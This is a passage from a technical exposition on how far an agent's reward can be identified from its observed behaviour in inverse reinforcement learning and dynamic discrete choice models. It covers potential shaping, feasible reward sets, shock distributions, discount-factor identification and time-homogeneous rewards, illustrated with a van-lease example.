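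Arcidiacono and Miller measure how much freedom a short panel adds. Suppose the discount factor and shock distribution are known, and one action's reward is zero in every state and period. In a long panel, these assumptions would determine all the other rewards. In a short panel, the degree of underidentification is at most the number of states the agent can reach just after the data end, minus one. We subtract one because, as with the deposit, adding a constant to every later value doesn't change the agent's choices. For lease records that stop after week 7, at most two numbers stay free. If we do not fix any action's reward, the eight observed weeks add another 24 free numbers.

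One could remove the extra freedom by setting all values after the last observed period to zero, as if the problem ended there. Arcidiacono and Miller call the limitation of this approach "crippling", because every inferred reward then depends on an arbitrary assumption that changes with the length of the panel. For the van, it would mean assuming that the courier doesn't care about its condition at the start of week 8. With one more week of data, the assumption would move to the start of week 9. In the two-state example, an observer who saw only step 0 and set later values to zero would infer a reward of 1.386 for the trip to B, even if the agent makes the trip only because it likes being at B.

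Sometimes the environment itself makes the distant future irrelevant. Arcidiacono and Miller call this finite dependence: after two different choices today, some pattern of later choices leads to the same distribution of states within a few periods. Suppose a service always restored the van to sound condition. Whatever the courier did in week 4, a service in week 5 would produce a sound van in week 6, so the value of week 6 onward would cancel from the comparison. The value of each condition in week 5 would be

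v_5(s) = r_5(s, service) − λ log π_5(service|s) + γ v_6(sound),

where the last term is the same for every s. If a service also costs the same whatever the van's condition, and couriers in week 5 service a worn van with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.1, a sound van is worth λ log 3, or about 1.10λ, more than a worn one. The difference between the rewards for driving and for a service in week 4 then follows from the observed choices.

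This works without any data from the end of the lease, but only if the observer knows how the reward for a service in week 5 varies with the van's condition. The observer could assume it is zero in every condition, but cannot confirm this from the choices. The observer also cannot recover the reward differences in the last observed week without the choices from the week after.

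## How do the fitting rewards differ from one another?

The three rewards in the two-state example differ on whether the agent likes B, but they give the same difference in total reward when the agent changes plan. An agent that starts in A and always goes to B collects 1.386 more than one that always stays in A, whichever of the three rewards we use. Subtracting one consistent reward from another shows that this holds in general.

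### The difference is potential shaping

Take two rewards r and r' that fit the same policy, with value functions v and v'. Write each with the theorem's formula and subtract. The soft advantage λ log π_t(a|s) cancels, which leaves

r'_t(s,a) − r_t(s,a) = Φ_t(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) Φ_{t+1}(s'), with Φ_t(s) = v'_t(s) − v_t(s).

Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping, and Φ is called the potential. If the observer knows the terminal reward, both value functions equal g at time T, so Φ_T = 0. Conversely, shaping a consistent reward with any potential that is zero at time T gives another consistent reward, because the result is the theorem's formula with v + Φ in place of v. Shaping one consistent reward with all such potentials therefore gives all the others. Kang states the same equivalence for infinite horizons, where the potential does not change over time.

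We can read the shaping term as a series of fair bets. The agent collects Φ_t(s) in state s at step t, but the reward for the action that led there already subtracts the discounted average of what it could collect. The simplest case is adding a constant to every reward, where the potential is the discounted sum of that constant over the remaining steps.

### Every policy gains the same amount

Add up the shaping terms along one run of states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, using the potential of the state that actually came next:

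Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t [ Φ_t(s_t) − γ Φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) ] = Φ_0(s_0) − γ^T Φ_T(s_T).

The sum telescopes because each potential from step 1 to step T−1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last potentials.

The shaping term in our rewards contains the average potential of the next state instead of the actual one, but the two have the same expectation. Let J(π; r) be the expected discounted return of a policy π under the reward r, including the terminal reward. With Φ_T = 0, taking expectations gives

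J(π; r') = J(π; r) + E[Φ_0(s_0)].

The last term depends on how the problem starts and not on what the agent does, so it is the same for every policy. For any two policies π and ρ that start from the same distribution of states, it cancels:

J(π; r') − J(ρ; r') = J(π; r) − J(ρ; r).

All consistent rewards give the same difference in expected return between any two policies, as long as the environment, discount factor and horizon stay the same. The policies need not be optimal for any reward, and they may depend on the history of the run. The observer must know λ, because it sets the units of reward.

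Here are the expected returns in the two-state example for an agent that starts in A, without the entropy bonus. The agent's action at step 1 doesn't affect them, because both actions give the same reward at that step.

| Policy at step 0 | Likes the trip | Likes B | Paid to enter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to B | −0.916 | 0.693 | −0.916 |
| Go to B with probability 0.8 | −1.194 | 0.416 | −1.194 |
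| Always stay in A | −2.303 | −0.693 | −2.303 |

The potential that turns "Likes the trip" into "Likes B" is 1.609 in both states at step 0, and at step 1 it is 0 in A and 1.386 in B. For instance, the reward for moving from A at step 0 becomes −0.223 + 1.609 − 1.386 = 0. Every entry in the second column is 1.609 higher than the matching entry in the first, so the gaps between rows are the same in both columns.

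The observer can compute these differences without choosing among the rewards. Suppose there is no terminal reward, and consider some other policy q under the myopic reward λ log π_t(a|s). In state s at step t, its average reward plus its entropy bonus is

−λ Σ_a q_t(a|s) log( q_t(a|s) / π_t(a|s) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The observed policy earns zero in total, so switching to q costs the agent

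λ Σ_t γ^t E_q[ KL( q_t(·|s_t) ‖ π_t(·|s_t) ) ],

where the expectation is over the states that q visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this identity without discounting. It contains no reward, and every consistent reward gives the same answer, since a policy's entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward. If the courier drives with probability 0.73 in every week and condition, a policy of never booking a service would cost 12 × 0.315λ, or about 3.8λ, over the undiscounted lease.

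The infinite-horizon version of this result comes from van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They use the logarithm of the observed policy as a "pseudo-reward" and construct confidence intervals for the resulting estimates. They also consider an agent who loses some of its options, as when a hospital restricts the treatments a doctor may prescribe. Shaping changes the total value of every action in a state by the same amount, including the actions that remain, so every consistent reward predicts the same new policy and the same change in value. This too requires the transition law and discount factor to stay the same.

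### What the agreement leaves open

The fitting rewards agree on totals, but an observer often wants to know what makes up those totals. An observer can learn from a courier's behaviour that never servicing the van would reduce the total reward over the lease by 3.8λ, but not how much of the loss comes from missing services and how much from driving a worn van, or in which weeks it falls. Even knowing the total return of every possible run would not settle this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which lets rewards depend on the next state, proves that shaping with a potential that is zero in every starting state leaves the return of every possible run unchanged.

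The fitting rewards can also differ in how they rank starting states. The three rewards in the table make A and B equally good places to start. Adding 3 to the reward of both actions in B at step 0 gives a new reward that fits the policy just as well, but makes starting in B worth 3 more than starting in A. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as "credit" assigned to each state, which shifts the value of every policy that starts there.

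The same applies partway through the lease. Consistent rewards all give the same comparison between any two plans for the remaining weeks, but they can assign different values to the van's present condition. They also don't determine whether the courier was right to sign the lease, because declining it is not one of the policies.

Rewards that fit the same behaviour can also differ in risk. Suppose a service turns a worn van into a sound one with probability 0.8, and driving never does. If we shape the reward by giving a sound van in week 11 a potential of €50, then, ignoring discounting, a service on a worn van in week 10 pays €40 less, and the courier gets €50 more the following week if the service worked. The total is €10 higher if the service works and €40 lower if it doesn't. The expected return is unchanged, so the shaping makes no difference to an agent that maximises it, but the spread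 of possible returns is different. Someone who used the inferred reward to look for a policy with a reliable income could therefore get different answers from two rewards that fit equally well.

### Safe in one environment or in all of them

Potential shaping comes from reward design, where the designer knows the reward and wants to change it without changing the best behaviour. The designer may add rewards for progress to help a learning agent find a distant goal. If these extra rewards are badly chosen, the agent may do better by collecting them repeatedly than by reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

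Ng and colleagues show that adding the difference in potential between successive states to the reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment. They also show that any other extra reward may lead to a worse policy, unless we assume more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive factor also preserves the optimal policy. Papers on shaping usually write the extra reward as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is our expression with Φ replaced by −Φ.

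*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step of a loop can carry a positive shaping reward, although people sometimes say that shaping adds nothing around a loop. With our sign convention, a potential of 10 in every state and a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds 10 − 9 = 1 at each step. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10 for every policy, so the agent gains nothing by going round the loop.

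Ng and colleagues ask which changes to the reward are safe in every environment. In the inverse problem the environment is fixed, so more changes are safe for an agent that simply maximises its reward. Suppose such a courier always drives a sound van. Cutting the reward for servicing a sound van by another €100 in one week leaves this behaviour optimal, but no potential produces that change. Because Φ_T = 0 and the rewards in later weeks do not change, every later potential must be zero. The potential of a sound van in the week of the cut would then have to be both zero, to leave the reward for driving unchanged, and −€100, to cut the reward for servicing.

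This helps to explain why Cao and colleagues, comparing the two results, write that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that correspond to a given policy when the transition law is fixed. Their remark is true of the ordinary maximising agents in the 1999 theorem, so it does not contradict the subtraction at the start of this section, which applies to soft-optimal agents. A soft-optimal courier would respond to the €100 cut by servicing sound vans less often, because its choice probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. A maximiser's choices depend only on which action is best. For soft-optimal agents, we can therefore derive potential shaping from a single environment, whereas Ng and colleagues needed to consider many.

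The 1999 theorem allows a reward to depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues also remark that this adds nothing in a fixed environment, because we can replace the reward with its average over next states. If a service works with probability 0.8, a bonus of €10 when it works and a fine of €40 when it fails average to zero, so the courier's choices stay the same. If the garage improved and the probability rose to 0.9, the same scheme would be worth €5 per service, and the courier would book more services.

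### Potentials that change over time, and potentials at the end

The potential in the 1999 theorem depends only on the state, whereas ours may also change from step to step. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, because some programs adjusted the potential while the agent was learning. They proved that the potential does not have to converge before the agent can, contrary to one published view. If the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit, the sum still telescopes, and the return changes only by the potential of the first state at the starting time. They also ran experiments with random potentials that never converged.

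Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that when a run stops after N steps, the potential of the final state remains in the sum, and the agent's actions affect which state that is. In his example, an agent chooses between two goals, one worth 0 and the other 100. With his sign convention, the designer gives the worthless goal a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one a potential of 10. The agent then receives 1000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the wrong goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final transition, but the same problem can then arise one step before the goals. Setting the final state's potential to zero solves the problem.

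This is the condition Φ_T = 0 that we obtained from a known terminal reward. If the observer doesn't know the terminal reward, Φ_T need not be zero, in which case the two explanations have different terminal rewards, g and g + Φ_T. The added γ^T Φ_T(s_T) cancels the final term of the telescoping sum. Differences in total return between policies are therefore still the same under both explanations, provided we count the terminal reward, but the part of those differences earned before the end can differ. In Grześ's example the designer changed the earlier rewards without making the matching change to the terminal reward.

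All these equivalences concern an agent that has finished learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can change how quickly an agent learns, although it doesn't change the preferences the potential encodes. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in an experienced courier might therefore produce different behaviour in a novice.

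### States and actions the agent never reaches

With finitely many states and actions, the observer can in principle know the policy everywhere. Positions and steering angles vary continuously, and there a policy assigns a probability density to actions instead of a probability to each one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to this case for an undiscounted problem with a finite horizon, no terminal reward and a fixed distribution of starting states. They add a bounded function h_t(s,a) to the reward and prove that three statements are equivalent:

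- The soft-optimal agent produces the same distribution of trajectories as before.
- h is a shaping term plus a function that is zero, with probability one, at every state and action the agent encounters.
- If h were the whole reward, its advantage under the agent's policy would be zero, with probability one, wherever the agent goes.

The advantage here is the ordinary one, without entropy. It is the expected return from taking an action and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy all along. If the shaping term Φ_t(s) − E[Φ_{t+1}(s')] is the entire reward, every action in state s gives Φ_{T−1}(s) at the last step. One step earlier, an action gives Φ_{T−2}(s) minus the average of Φ_{T−1}, and the agent receives that average at the last step, so the expected total is Φ_{T−2}(s) whatever the action. The same happens at every earlier step, so a shaping term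 has zero advantage everywhere under every policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove the converse, that any reward with this property must be a shaping term. Two rewards that fit the same complete policy therefore differ by a reward that gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

The subtraction we started with proves that equal behaviour implies shaping. If the trajectories have the same distribution, the logarithms of the two policies agree wherever the agent goes, so h must equal the shaping term there. Elsewhere h can take any value, unless the observer knows the policy's density at every state and action, in which case h must equal the shaping term everywhere.

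In a finite problem, the further freedom applies only to states that no policy could reach at a given step from the starting states, because a soft-optimal agent tries every action and so can reach all the others. For example, a broken van is unreachable in week 0 if every lease begins with a sound one. Reachability does not depend on the reward, so the observer can work out from the environment which states are unreachable at each step. No policy can earn the rewards there, so they don't affect the comparison of policies.

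When actions are continuous, the argument that h raises every policy's return by the same amount covers only policies that have a density, as the soft-optimal one does. Suppose two rewards are identical except that one gives a driver an extra million for steering at exactly 10 degrees. A soft-optimal driver spreads its choices over a range of angles and hits exactly 10 degrees with probability zero, so both rewards produce the same behaviour. But a policy of always steering at exactly 10 degrees, which has no density, would receive the million under only one of them.

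Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also apply the theorem to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Some changes to the weights amount to shaping, and which changes do so does not depend on the true weights. In the two-state example, let w_1 be the reward for heading to B at step 0 and w_2 the reward for being in B at step 1. Raising w_2 and lowering w_1 by the same amount is shaping, with a potential at B in step 1. Their bound on the squared estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n recorded trajectories, does not count errors of this kind. More trajectories would make the estimate of w_1 + w_2 more precise without reducing the uncertainty in w_1 − w_2.

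## Does the result depend on how the agent is assumed to choose?

The theorem assumes a soft-optimal agent whose temperature and discount factor the observer knows. Other models assume an agent that always takes the best action, has tastes that vary from day to day, or values randomness in a way that entropy doesn't measure. The value function can still be chosen freely in all of these models, but the first term of the formula, λ log π_t(a|s), changes. That term is the part that behaviour determines.

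### Agents that always take the best action

Without the entropy bonus, the value of a state is the largest of its action values, V_t(s) = max_a Q_t(s,a). A policy is optimal if every action it takes attains this maximum. For any reward, let b_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − Q_t(s,a) be the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. Writing out Q_t, solving for the reward and calling the value function v gives

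r_t(s,a) = v_t(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) v_{t+1}(s') − b_t(s,a).

The shortfall b_t(s,a) is zero for actions the agent takes, and zero or positive for the others.

Conversely, choose any v with v_T = g and any shortfalls of this kind. Working backwards from the end, we find that the total value of each action is v_t(s) − b_t(s,a). The agent takes at least one action in each state, so the largest of these totals is v_t(s). Therefore v is the value function of the reward we built, and the observed policy is optimal for that reward.

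Researchers call the set of all such rewards the feasible reward set. Metelli and co-authors derived an explicit formula for it for infinite horizons in 2021, and Lindner and colleagues gave the finite-horizon version in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Suppose the courier always takes the same action in a given condition and week. The 36 values are still free, and so are 36 shortfalls, one for each rejected action, as long as no shortfall is negative. Together they span all 72 dimensions of the space of rewards. With no terminal reward, setting all of them to zero again gives the all-zero reward.

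Suppose the agent in the two-state example always heads for B at step 0 and always stays at step 1. Its reward then has to satisfy four inequalities, rather than the four equations required for the soft-optimal agent. If we draw the eight rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, they fit this behaviour with probability at least 1/16, compared with zero for the soft-optimal agent.

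The rewards that fit also no longer imply the same loss from a change of plan. Under a reward with shortfalls b, a policy ρ earns E_ρ[Σ_t γ^t b_t(s_t,a_t)] less than the observed policy, and the observer knows only that this difference is not negative. If a strictly optimal courier always services a worn van, the observer can't tell whether driving it instead would lose €5 or €5,000.

When a strictly optimal agent takes several actions in the same state, they must all be equally good. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it matters whether the expert plays an action, not how often. If the agent in our example is a strict maximiser, heading for B with probability 0.8 means that it is indifferent between the two destinations, as it would be if the probability were 0.99. The extra reward for the trip to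 B and the extra reward for being there must now add up to zero instead of 1.386, but that total can still be split between them in any way.

### Estimating the whole set

Since behaviour does not single out one reward, some researchers try to estimate the entire feasible set. Metelli and colleagues study this for a finite horizon, with no discounting or terminal reward, and with every reward between −1 and 1. Without this bound on rewards, values could be arbitrarily large, and a slight error in the transition law could put some rewards that fit the behaviour arbitrarily far from the estimated set.

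The observer in their model has a simulator. For any state, action and step, it returns a random next state and a sample of the expert's action. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one, which is the greatest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. To bring this below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of the order of

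(T³nm/ε²) (n + log(1/δ)).

An algorithm that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the number of samples by about eight. If the transition law is the same at every step, the factor is four, because samples from one step help with the others.

These samples are used to learn the environment, since the lower bound holds even if the observer already knows the expert's policy. An observer who also knew the transition law, as in our idealised problem, could write down the set without sampling, but the set would be no smaller.

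Earlier and later results use different kinds of data, so their bounds are hard to compare directly. The algorithm in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explores by running whole trajectories and needs on the order of T⁵nm/ε² of them, for what Metelli and colleagues describe as a simpler problem. With a fixed set of recordings, the observer can't go back to fill gaps. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reviews work that instead estimates the tightest sets inside and around the feasible set that such recordings allow. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes an approach that learns the mapping from values and shortfalls to rewards, which gives the observer the formula above with v and b left open. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who are not optimal.

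Metelli and colleagues show that ruling out some rewards in advance can make the problem harder. Without such restrictions, a small error in the transition law causes only a small error in the feasible set. If the reward may depend only on the state, a small error in the transition law can cause a large one in the feasible set. In their example, the expert's action leads to a good state slightly more often than the alternative does, so a reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one fits. If the observer's estimate of this probability is slightly too low, the bad state's reward must be at least as high as the good state's, and every reward in the estimated set differs from the true one by at least 1 somewhere. If the reward could also depend on the action, a small added reward for the expert's action would offset the error.

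### Agents whose tastes vary at random

A courier might service the van on some days and not on others because of circumstances the observer can't see, such as a friend working at the garage that day. In economists' dynamic discrete choice model, these circumstances are represented by a private shock ε_a for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q_a + ε_a. Kang proves that this agent is equivalent to the soft-optimal agent when the shocks are Gumbel with unit scale, and the same argument works for any scale λ.

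Let the shocks be independent, with mean zero and distribution function

P(ε_a ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/λ − c)),

where c ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The largest of the sums is below x only if all of them are, so we multiply the probabilities:

P(max_a (Q_a + ε_a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/λ − c)), with V = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_a/λ).

This is the distribution of a single shock shifted up by V, so the expected value of the best action is V, as in the second soft Bellman equation.

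The joint density of action a being best and its sum equalling x, divided by the density of the maximum at x, is exp((Q_a − V)/λ). This ratio is the probability that a is best given that the maximum is x. Since it doesn't depend on x, it is also the overall probability that a is best, as in the third soft Bellman equation. On a finite horizon, both models start from the same terminal reward. If their state values agree at step t+1, their action values agree at step t, and so do their choice probabilities and state values, so by induction the models agree at every step.

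The ratio does not depend on x, so the value the agent ends up with is independent of which action it chose. In the earlier example, driving had a total value of 2, a service had a total value of 1, and the state was worth 2.31. When the courier chooses to drive, the average shock in favour of driving is 0.31. When the courier chooses a service, which happens less often, the average shock in its favour is 1.31, so value plus shock averages 2.31 in both cases. The term −λ log π_t(a|s) is the entropy bonus for an action in one model and the average shock when that action is chosen in the other.

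The equivalence requires shocks to be drawn independently at every step. A courier who has disliked one garage since the start of the lease violates this requirement, because their choices in one week help predict their choices in the next, even given the van's condition.

### Shocks with other distributions

The shocks need not follow a Gumbel distribution. If they follow another known, continuous distribution, the formula changes but the value function can still be chosen freely. This follows from the Hotz–Miller inversion. For a given distribution of shocks, the differences between action values determine the choice probabilities, and Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the differences can also be recovered from the probabilities.

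With two actions, for example, the courier drives if Q_drive − Q_service exceeds the difference between the two shocks. If F is the distribution function of the difference in shocks, the probability of driving is F(Q_drive − Q_service). When F is continuous and strictly increasing, applying its inverse to the observed probability gives Q_drive − Q_service.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use a version that covers any number of actions. There is a function ψ_a, which depends only on the distribution of the shocks, such that V_t(s) − Q_t(s,a) = ψ_a(π_t(·|s)). For mean-zero Gumbel shocks, ψ_a is −λ log π_t(a|s). In a nested logit model, where the shocks to similar actions are correlated, it also depends on the total probability of the group to which the action belongs. Writing out Q_t and solving for the reward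 gives

r_t(s,a) = −ψ_a(π_t(·|s)) + v_t(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) v_{t+1}(s').

If the shocks can take any values, every policy that gives each action positive probability is possible. The backward argument from the theorem then applies again, so any value function v with v_T = g yields a reward that fits the behaviour.

Suppose the shocks in the two-state example are normal and the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that heads for B with probability 0.8 then values B 0.84 more than A. With Gumbel shocks and λ = 1, the difference in value was 1.386, which is 0.76 standard deviations of the difference between two such shocks. The choice of distribution therefore affects how strong the preference seems, but doesn't determine how much of it comes from the trip and how much from being in B. Abbring and Daljord mention that Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices do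 not identify the distribution, so the observer has to assume it.

### Other rewards for randomness

We can also replace the entropy bonus with −Ω(q), where Ω is a known, differentiable and strictly convex function. In each state, the agent then picks the distribution q that maximises Σ_a q_a Q_a − Ω(q). The entropy bonus is the case Ω(q) = λ Σ_a q_a log q_a.

Let π be the best distribution and Ω_a(π) the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a. If every action has positive probability, Q_a − Ω_a(π) must be the same for all actions, since otherwise the agent would gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. The value of the state is V = Σ_a π_a Q_a − Ω(π). Combining these two facts gives

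Q_a − V = Ω_a(π) − Σ_b π_b Ω_b(π) + Ω(π).

The right-hand side depends only on the policy and the known function Ω. It replaces the soft advantage in the formula for the reward, and for the entropy bonus it reduces to λ log π_a. Because the objective is strictly concave, a policy π that satisfies this equation is the unique best choice. As before, v can be chosen freely.

For example, let Ω(q) = (κ/2) Σ_a q_a². The difference in total value between two actions is then κ times the difference between their probabilities, so in the two-state example, heading for B is worth 0.6κ more to the agent than heading for A. With this Ω, an agent may also never take a bad action. The observer then learns only an upper limit on that action's total value, and the reward formula includes a shortfall b_t for it, as it did for strict maximisers.

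In all the models so far, the agent compares only the total values of its actions, so none of them can pin down v.

### An unknown temperature

If the observer does not know λ, the set of fitting rewards has one more dimension, the scale of the soft advantage, unless the agent chooses all actions with equal probability everywhere. For the van lease, the number of free dimensions rises from 36 to 37. In the two-state example, the preference for heading to B is 1.386 if λ = 1 and 2.773 if λ = 2.

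Measuring the terminal reward in euros does not determine λ, because the theorem holds for every λ with the same g. To find λ, the observer must know how many euros better one action is than another. Suppose the courier's accounts show that a service on a worn van in week 11 costs €60 in lost takings and raises the expected deposit by €100. Ignoring discounting, a service is then worth €40 more than driving. If couriers book one 73% of the time, the log of the odds is about 1, so λ is about €40.

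### An unknown discount factor

We cannot infer how patient the agent is from its policy alone. According to Hao and colleagues, most empirical studies assume an annual discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, but several recent studies that estimated it found values below 0.9.

To estimate how much an agent weighs the future, economists look for something that changes the agent's future without changing its present reward. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American prescription drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who ignores the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead would start earlier, even though the price they pay for a prescription has not yet changed.

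Abbring and Daljord formalise this by assuming that the reward is the same in two known situations and setting the reward for one reference action to zero. For infinite horizons, they prove that only finitely many discount factors below any given number less than 1 fit the choices. More than one may still fit, as in one of their numerical examples, where 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices.

A separate theorem applies to finite horizons, where the two situations may be at different times. Apart from degenerate cases, the number of discount factors that fit is at most the number of steps left after the earlier situation. In general, the data must cover the whole horizon.

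Here is how this works for the last two weeks of the van lease. Let λ = 1, ignore breakdowns and the deposit, and suppose a service pays zero in every week and condition. Assume that driving a worn van pays the same in week 10 as in week 11. We observe the following:

- In week 11, couriers service a worn van with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.1.
- In week 10, they service a worn van with probability 0.5.
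- A service in week 10 raises the chance of a sound van in week 11 by 0.8.

The week 11 probabilities are the same as in the earlier example of finite dependence, so a sound van that week is again worth log 3 = 1.10 more than a worn one. A service in week 10 therefore has a future gain of 0.8 × 1.10γ = 0.88γ. In week 11, when there is no future, driving a worn van is worth log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 more than a service. In week 10 the two are equally good, so the future gain must offset this 0.85, which gives γ = 0.96.

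This estimate depends on the reward assumed for a service. If the reward is 0.5 lower for servicing a worn van than a sound one, a sound van is worth 1.60 more in week 11, and the same choices imply γ = 0.66. The observer cannot tell from these choices whether the couriers are patient or dislike servicing worn vans.

There may also be no discount factor that fits. In the two-state example, if the reward for staying is zero and the reward for moving out of A is the same at both steps, then A and B are equally valuable at step 1. Future rewards therefore give no reason to prefer B at step 0, whatever γ is. The odds of moving out of A should then be the same at both steps, but they are 4 to 1 at step 0 and even at step 1.

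Hao and colleagues replace the assumption of two equal rewards with more general assumptions about the reward's shape, for instance that it increases with some state variable or has diminishing returns. These assumptions lead to polynomial equations and inequalities in γ, with degree at most the number of states. The results require an infinite horizon and a reward and transition law that do not change over time, so they do not apply to the van lease.

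### Linear control with a quadratic reward

In the linear systems that Kalman studied, states and actions are real numbers and the reward is quadratic. Cao and colleagues study the soft-optimal version of this problem with an infinite horizon and random noise, where the optimal action has a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state. They show that requiring a quadratic reward still leaves three numbers free: the coefficients of s² and s in the value function, and a constant.

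The same calculation works on a finite horizon. A quadratic reward has six coefficients at each step, for s², sa, a², s, a and the constant. The policy supplies three numbers, which are the slope and intercept of the mean action and the variance of the action. We can choose the value function's three coefficients freely at every step from 0 to T−1, which leaves 3T free numbers.

As an example, let s be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a the driver's correction, so that the next distance is s + a plus some noise with mean zero and constant variance. Suppose that the driver's correction is normally distributed with mean −s/2 and variance λ, so the driver corrects half the distance on average. There is no discounting, and the terminal reward is −s²/4. At every step before the last, the following rewards all fit, up to constants:

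| Value function v_t(s), before the end | Reward r_t(s,a) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −(a + s/2)²/2 |
| −s²/4 | −s²/8 − a²/4 |
| s²/2 | −s²/8 − 3sa/2 − a² |

Under the first reward, the driver doesn't care where the car is and likes to correct half the distance. The second is the kind of reward an engineer would write, with penalties for distance from the centre and for effort. Under the third, the driver would rather be far from the centre, because large corrections bring a high reward there. As a check, substituting the average correction a = −s/2 into the third reward gives 3s²/8. The car ends up at s/2 on average, where the value is s²/8, and the two add up to s²/2, the value at s.

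## When does requiring the same reward at every step pin it down?

All of these models of choice leave the value function free, but restricting the reward can remove that freedom. So far we have let the reward change from step to step. An observer may have good reason to think it doesn't, since a worn van presumably earns as much in week 3 as in week 4. A reward is time-homogeneous if it is the same function of state and action at every step, and we write it r(s,a), without the subscript.

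In the two-state example, this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. As before, both actions must pay the same in A at step 1, and both must pay the same in B, which leaves two unknown numbers, r(A) and r(B). These are now the rewards at step 0 as well, so the trip to B cannot carry a reward of its own. The agent's preference for B at step 0 can only come from being there at step 1. Since it heads for B with odds of 4 to 1,

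r(B) − r(A) = log 4 = 1.386.

The reward is −0.693 in A and 0.693 in B for every action, up to an additive constant. None of the three rewards in the earlier table is time-homogeneous. "Likes B" comes closest, because it has these values at step 1 but is zero at step 0.

### The end gets closer

At step 1 the agent chooses with nothing to follow. At step 0 it faces the same rewards with one more step to come, so any difference between its choices at the two steps must come from the future. The same comparison works on any horizon. Take the log odds of two actions a and b at step t, and subtract their log odds at the last step. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

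λ log( π_t(a|s) / π_t(b|s) ) − λ log( π_{T−1}(a|s) / π_{T−1}(b|s) ) = γ Σ_{s'} [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] (V_{t+1}(s') − g(s')).

The left-hand side is observable, and the right-hand side contains only continuation values, which the observer previously could not separate from rewards. As the end approaches, the observer in effect sees a series of experiments on one reward, each with a different amount of time left.

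Suppose the agent in the example had also headed for B with probability 0.8 at step 1. Since that is the last step, the reward for going to B would have to be 1.386 higher than the reward for going to A. The same difference at step 0 would fully explain the odds there, so being at A and being at B would have equal value. If the preference for B instead disappeared at the last step, it would have to come from the value of being at B rather than the reward for going there.

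An infinite horizon offers no such comparison, because the policy never changes, so n numbers stay free there even though the reward is time-homogeneous.

Economists also use changes in behaviour over time to identify rewards. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) studies agents who give the present extra weight over all later periods and foresee that they will keep doing so. In a finite-horizon model, the variation in their choice probabilities over time identifies their rewards together with the discount factor and the extra weight on the present.

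### Changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose two time-homogeneous rewards fit the same policy with the same known terminal reward. They must differ by potential shaping with Φ_T = 0. At the last step the shaping term is just Φ_{T−1}(s), which does not depend on the action. Because neither reward changes over time, their difference is this same function of the state at every step. Call it k(s). At earlier steps the potential must then satisfy

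Φ_t(s) = k(s) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) Φ_{t+1}(s') for every action a.

So Φ_t(s) is the expected discounted total of k from step t onward, and it must be the same whatever the agent does. We can therefore add k(s) to the reward without changing the policy exactly when the agent cannot influence this total. A constant k always meets this condition, and if no other k does, the reward is identified up to a constant.

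Identification fails if we change the two-state example so that both actions lead to the other state. The agent then alternates between A and B whatever it chooses. We can subtract 1 from the reward for both actions in B and add 1 to the reward for both actions in A without changing any choice. However long the horizon, the observer can learn how the two actions compare within each state, but not which state the agent prefers.

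Requiring the same reward at every step narrows it down more in the van lease example. Suppose a service restores a worn or broken van to sound condition with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A worn van breaks down with probability 0.2 when driven, and a broken van stays broken without a service. We can set k to zero for a sound van because adding a constant to k makes no difference.

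- For a broken van in week 10, the expected k in week 11 is k(broken) without a service and 0.2 k(broken) with one. These are equal only if k(broken) = 0.
- For a worn van, it is then 0.8 k(worn) after driving and 0.2 k(worn) after a service, so k(worn) = 0 too.

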